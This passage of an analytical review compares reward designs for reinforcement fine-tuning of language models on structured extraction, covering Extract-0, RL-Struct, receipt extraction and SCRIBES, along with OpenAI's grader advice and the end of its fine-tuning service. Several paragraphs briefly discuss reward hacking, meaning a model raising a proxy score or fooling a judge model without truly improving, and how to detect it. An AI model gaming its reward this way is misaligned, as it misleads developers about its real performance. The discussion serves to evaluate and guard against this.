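GRPO raised the average reward per valid output by only 0.009, which could easily be chance. If that average had stayed at 0.635 and only the share of valid outputs had changed, the mean reward would have risen to 0.565. The increase in valid outputs can therefore explain about 87% of the gain.

This may understate the improvement in values. The newly valid outputs probably belong to harder tasks and may have lowered the average. If they scored 0.50 and all the earlier valid outputs stayed valid, the average for those earlier outputs would have risen from 0.635 to 0.660. But the reward also gives zero to valid JSON that lacks a required field, which the validity rate doesn't count as a failure, so some of the remaining gain may come from fewer missing fields.

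Godoy also reports a 35.4% improvement during GRPO training, but this compares the starting reward of 0.488 with the single best step, 0.661. The reward settled at around 0.58 to 0.59 by the end, and the gain on the test tasks was 13%.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.457 on the same tasks, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.464. Neither had trained on this reward or on the conventions of these gold records, which can contradict the schema. In the examples that Godoy prints, the schema defines the entity name as a single string, but the gold record lists several names. A model that follows the schema would return one name and probably lose credit, while Extract-0 could learn the convention from its 280,128 training examples. Extract-0 was already ahead of GPT-4.1 after supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison is weak evidence that the reward helped.

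Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, deliberately put most of their reward on syntax. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write recipes as JSON, which is closer to composing a record than to extracting one. With their weights, the reward is

$$R = \text{valid} + \text{keys} + 0.5\,\text{format} + 0.5\,\text{F1} + 0.1\,\text{length}$$

The first term is 1 if the output parses, and the second is 1 if it has every mandatory field. The format term is worth up to 0.8 for wrapping the JSON in a labelled code block. F1 measures word overlap with the reference recipe, and the length term slightly penalizes outputs that are too long or too short. The maximum reward is 2.9, and a recipe with all its fields but entirely wrong values can still score 2.4.

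Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, the share of valid JSON rose from 72.1% to 92.1%, and the rate of invented field names fell from 14.1% to 1.5%. These gains are credible even though the reward targets structure, because a program can check both properties exactly. Content accuracy rose from 80.0% to 84.5%. This measure is 40% word-overlap F1, which is also in the reward, and 60% a GPT-4 rating, which is not. If the rating had stayed the same, F1 would have had to rise by about 11 points to produce the gain, so the rating probably rose. Hu and Wu report only the combined figure, so the size of that rise is unknown.

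They also removed three terms of the reward one at a time. Without the term for mandatory fields, structural accuracy fell from 89.7% to 45.6%, while content accuracy stayed at 85.0%. They never removed the F1 term, so its contribution is unknown. The paper's figures warrant some caution because it reports results for a PPO baseline trained with a memory-saving method but later lists that baseline as missing.

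The model learned syntax in roughly the first 100 training steps and improved its content afterwards. Hu and Wu attribute this order to their reward weights, but GRPO might produce it with many other weights too. Once every output in a group is valid and complete, the validity and completeness terms cancel, so word overlap mostly determines the ranking.

Constrained decoding can produce valid syntax without reinforcement learning. In the same experiments, it gave 100% valid JSON on the base model, although it ran about six times more slowly. If it had made all of Extract-0's outputs valid after supervised fine-tuning, and the newly valid outputs had scored as well as the others, the mean reward would have been 0.635, higher than GRPO achieved. Those outputs might well have scored lower, and constrained decoding can fail, as Ferguson and colleagues' tests with large schemas show. Still, it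 seems the natural baseline for any reward whose main effect is to make more outputs parseable.

### Fewer invented values on receipts

On receipts, GRPO mostly changed which mistakes the models made. Wang and colleagues report precision and F1 for their two larger models, and the usual formula for F1 then gives the recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{F1}\times\text{precision}}{2\times\text{precision}-\text{F1}}$$

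The table shows each score before and after GRPO. The recall figures are approximate because they are based on the assumption that each F1 score was calculated directly from the matching precision and recall.

| Model and fields | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, all fields | 0.832 → 0.879 | 0.723 → 0.725 | 0.774 → 0.795 |
| 4B, all fields | 0.813 → 0.869 | 0.735 → 0.705 | 0.772 → 0.779 |
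| 8B, line items | 0.735 → 0.766 | 0.576 → 0.545 | 0.646 → 0.637 |
| 4B, line items | 0.676 → 0.748 | 0.622 → 0.532 | 0.648 → 0.622 |

Precision rose in every row, but recall rose only in the first, and only slightly. This is the expected result of a reward that penalises invented values more than missing ones. For the 8B model, false positives fell from 410 to 128 for the invoice date and from 398 to 142 for the invoice number. An accounts department would probably welcome the change if it is mainly worried about invented numbers, but might prefer the 4B model before GRPO if it needs complete lists of purchases.

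Line-item scores may have fallen because the reward is averaged over fields, which gives the whole list of line items the same weight as the currency code. The model can gain more reward by improving several easy fields than by getting a long list right. Wang and colleagues also say an arithmetic reward made the records more consistent, but their printed reward formula has no term for sums.

None of these scores is independent of the reward, because the test uses the same rules and judge model. The scores for standardised dates and totals come closest, since a program checks them without the judge. F1 on these fields rose from 0.918 to 0.942 for the 8B model and from 0.896 to 0.930 for the 4B model. Fooling the judge could not have raised these scores, so the improvement is probably real.

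GRPO also worked without supervised fine-tuning, raising the 4B model's score from 0.750 to 0.878 on the standardised fields and from 0.759 to 0.856 on fields that require inference, such as the type of expense. This is good evidence that the reward itself improves extraction, but it doesn't show which part of the reward is responsible.

To choose the similarity measure for list items, Wang and colleagues had three people judge 400 difficult predictions. The best mixture of string overlap and embedding similarity agreed with them 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a mixture without embeddings. The difference is about 16 predictions, and it may be smaller on new data because the researchers chose the best mixture on the same 400. This evidence is limited, but embeddings may help when they are one part of a score and a separate rule checks the amounts. The 8B model's gain from GRPO was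 about as large when the test was scored without embeddings.

### A cheap reward and a separate test

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Scale Script-Based Scribes*, trained their system, SCRIBES, on one measure and tested it on others, which makes their results more informative. SCRIBES reads a web page and writes a script that extracts facts from it and from similar pages on the same site. Each fact is a triple, such as (hammer, price, amount). The task differs from filling in a fixed schema, but it requires the same comparison of extracted and gold values.

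To compute the reward, Liu and colleagues run the script on every page in a group of similar pages. They pair the closest extracted and gold triples by edit distance, then compute an F1 score, called fuzzy F1, from the pairs' similarities. For testing, a 70-billion-parameter judge model decides whether each pair of triples matches, and a second F1 score counts only the pairs it accepts. Liu and colleagues used fuzzy F1 in training to avoid calling the judge for every output.

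Two figures support this choice. The judge-based F1 agreed with human judgements 95% of the time, according to the earlier study that supplied the dataset. Across ten untrained systems, fuzzy F1 correlated with the judge-based F1 at 0.957.

The correlation gives only limited support for using fuzzy F1 as a reward. GPT-4o's scripts scored 44.5 on fuzzy F1 and a 14-billion-parameter model that read each page directly scored 43.5, but the judge reversed the order, giving them 24.4 and 29.9. More importantly, GRPO compares several scripts for the same page, and a correlation between the average scores of whole systems doesn't show that fuzzy F1 ranks those scripts correctly. Training could also weaken the correlation by teaching the model to raise fuzzy F1 without raising the judge's score.

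That does not seem to have happened on a large scale, because the judge's F1 rose clearly:

| Model | Best prompting, without training | After GRPO | After GRPO on additional web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 8.0 | 19.9 | 21.8 |
| 32B | 19.4 | 28.1 | 33.2 |

The test set is small, with pages from only 22 groups, but the gains are large and the training data contained none of those groups. The judge isn't fully independent of the edit-distance comparison, since it receives only the pairs that comparison has matched. Still, if it judges correctly, it rejects a wrong price that looks like the right one.

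Liu and colleagues also gave the extracted triples to other models to help them answer 416 questions about the pages. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.6%, or about 17 more right answers, and all five smaller models improved too. But the researchers didn't try triples from the same extraction model before reinforcement learning, so the results show that the triples are useful but not how much of their usefulness comes from the reward.

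A better extraction score did not always help GPT-4o answer the questions. Triples from a larger model that read every page directly scored 40.4 on the judge's F1, compared with 33.2 for the best SCRIBES model, but raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.2 points. A developer who knows how people will use the records should probably test that use directly.

A language model wrote the gold records for the additional web pages, which had no human annotations. The model's F1 on annotated pages was only about 40. Training on these web pages still helped after a first stage with human gold records. Runs that used the web pages from the start, alone or mixed equally with annotated pages, did not improve. For invoices, this suggests spending the annotation budget on a small, accurate set first and adding machine-written gold records later.

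One comparison in the study varied which pages the reward tested each script on. When the reward used only the page the model had read, the judge's F1 on the other pages was 9.5, compared with 16.7 when it used the whole group. Both versions used fuzzy F1, so the result doesn't compare exact match with similarity.

### What OpenAI advises

OpenAI has offered reinforcement learning as a service, and its guides are probably the most widely read advice on choosing a reward. OpenAI recommends "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because gradual changes in the score indicate which changes in the output matter. For extraction, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends continuous measures such as F1 over text spans, fuzzy text matching and numerical accuracy checks.

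This advice is most clearly a reason to avoid rewarding only perfect records. Exact match on each field is compatible with it, because it already gives a record a graded score.

OpenAI's example uses both kinds of comparison. It scores a person's name by fuzzy matching and an email address by exact match, then averages the two scores. An output with the right address gets at least 0.5, which is the most an output with the wrong address can get, however well the name matches.

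That guarantee depends on the address having half the weight. With five equally weighted fields, an output with a wrong total and four perfect text fields scores 0.80, while one with the right total and an average similarity of 0.70 on the text fields scores 0.76. Multiplying the scores, which OpenAI's formulas also allow, would give zero to any output with a wrong total. But if every output in a group misread the total, they would all score zero and the model would learn nothing from that group.

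OpenAI suggests using text similarity or a judge model when a string check gives too little credit to "1" for "1.0". Text similarity works poorly for a number on its own, because edit similarity gives "1" a score of 0.33 against "1.0" but gives the wrong answer "7.0" a score of 0.67. OpenAI's service also lets developers supply their own grading program, which could parse the numbers before comparing them.

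OpenAI does not explain why it restricts embedding similarity to evaluation. Microsoft, which offers reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI models on its own cloud, lists nearly the same text-similarity measures in its guide but leaves out embedding similarity.

Some of the advice concerns the task more than the reward. OpenAI warns that a task is too fuzzy if two careful people often disagree about the right answer, and suggests splitting it into clearer parts. For example, a schema could replace the late-fee clause with a percentage, a billing period and a number of days, which an equality test can score without embeddings or a judge. Output A would then get all three right and Output B two. This works only if most clauses fit the same pattern, since a clause with an unusual condition would lose information.

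For judge models, OpenAI advises collecting answers that experts have ranked and checking that the judge ranks them the same way. To detect reward hacking, it recommends comparing the judge's scores with those of human experts. Microsoft's guide suggests looking for a large divergence between the training and validation rewards. But both rewards come from the same grader, so a trick that works on every document would raise both, and a gap between them is more likely to reveal overfitting. Comparing the judge's scores with experts' scores is slower but much better suited to detecting reward hacking.

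### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

Developers will soon be unable to follow this advice on OpenAI's own platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a May 7, 2026 notice about self-serve fine-tuning, which no longer accepts new users. According to an email quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

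Reinforcement learning may end sooner. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, users write that o4-mini is the only model open to this kind of training and that it has its own shutdown date in 2026. OpenAI will also make existing evaluations read-only on October 31, 2026, and shut down its separate evaluation platform on November 30, according to its *Deprecations* schedule. Embedding similarity was available only for evaluation, so it will presumably disappear then, about five weeks before the last fine-tuning jobs.

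In May 2026, Microsoft still offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, and of GPT-5 in a private preview. Developers can also train an openly available model themselves, as all four teams above did. Godoy spent $196 on Extract-0, including $56 on reinforcement learning, and used a single data-centre graphics card. Hu and Wu trained their model in about 11 hours on a consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory.
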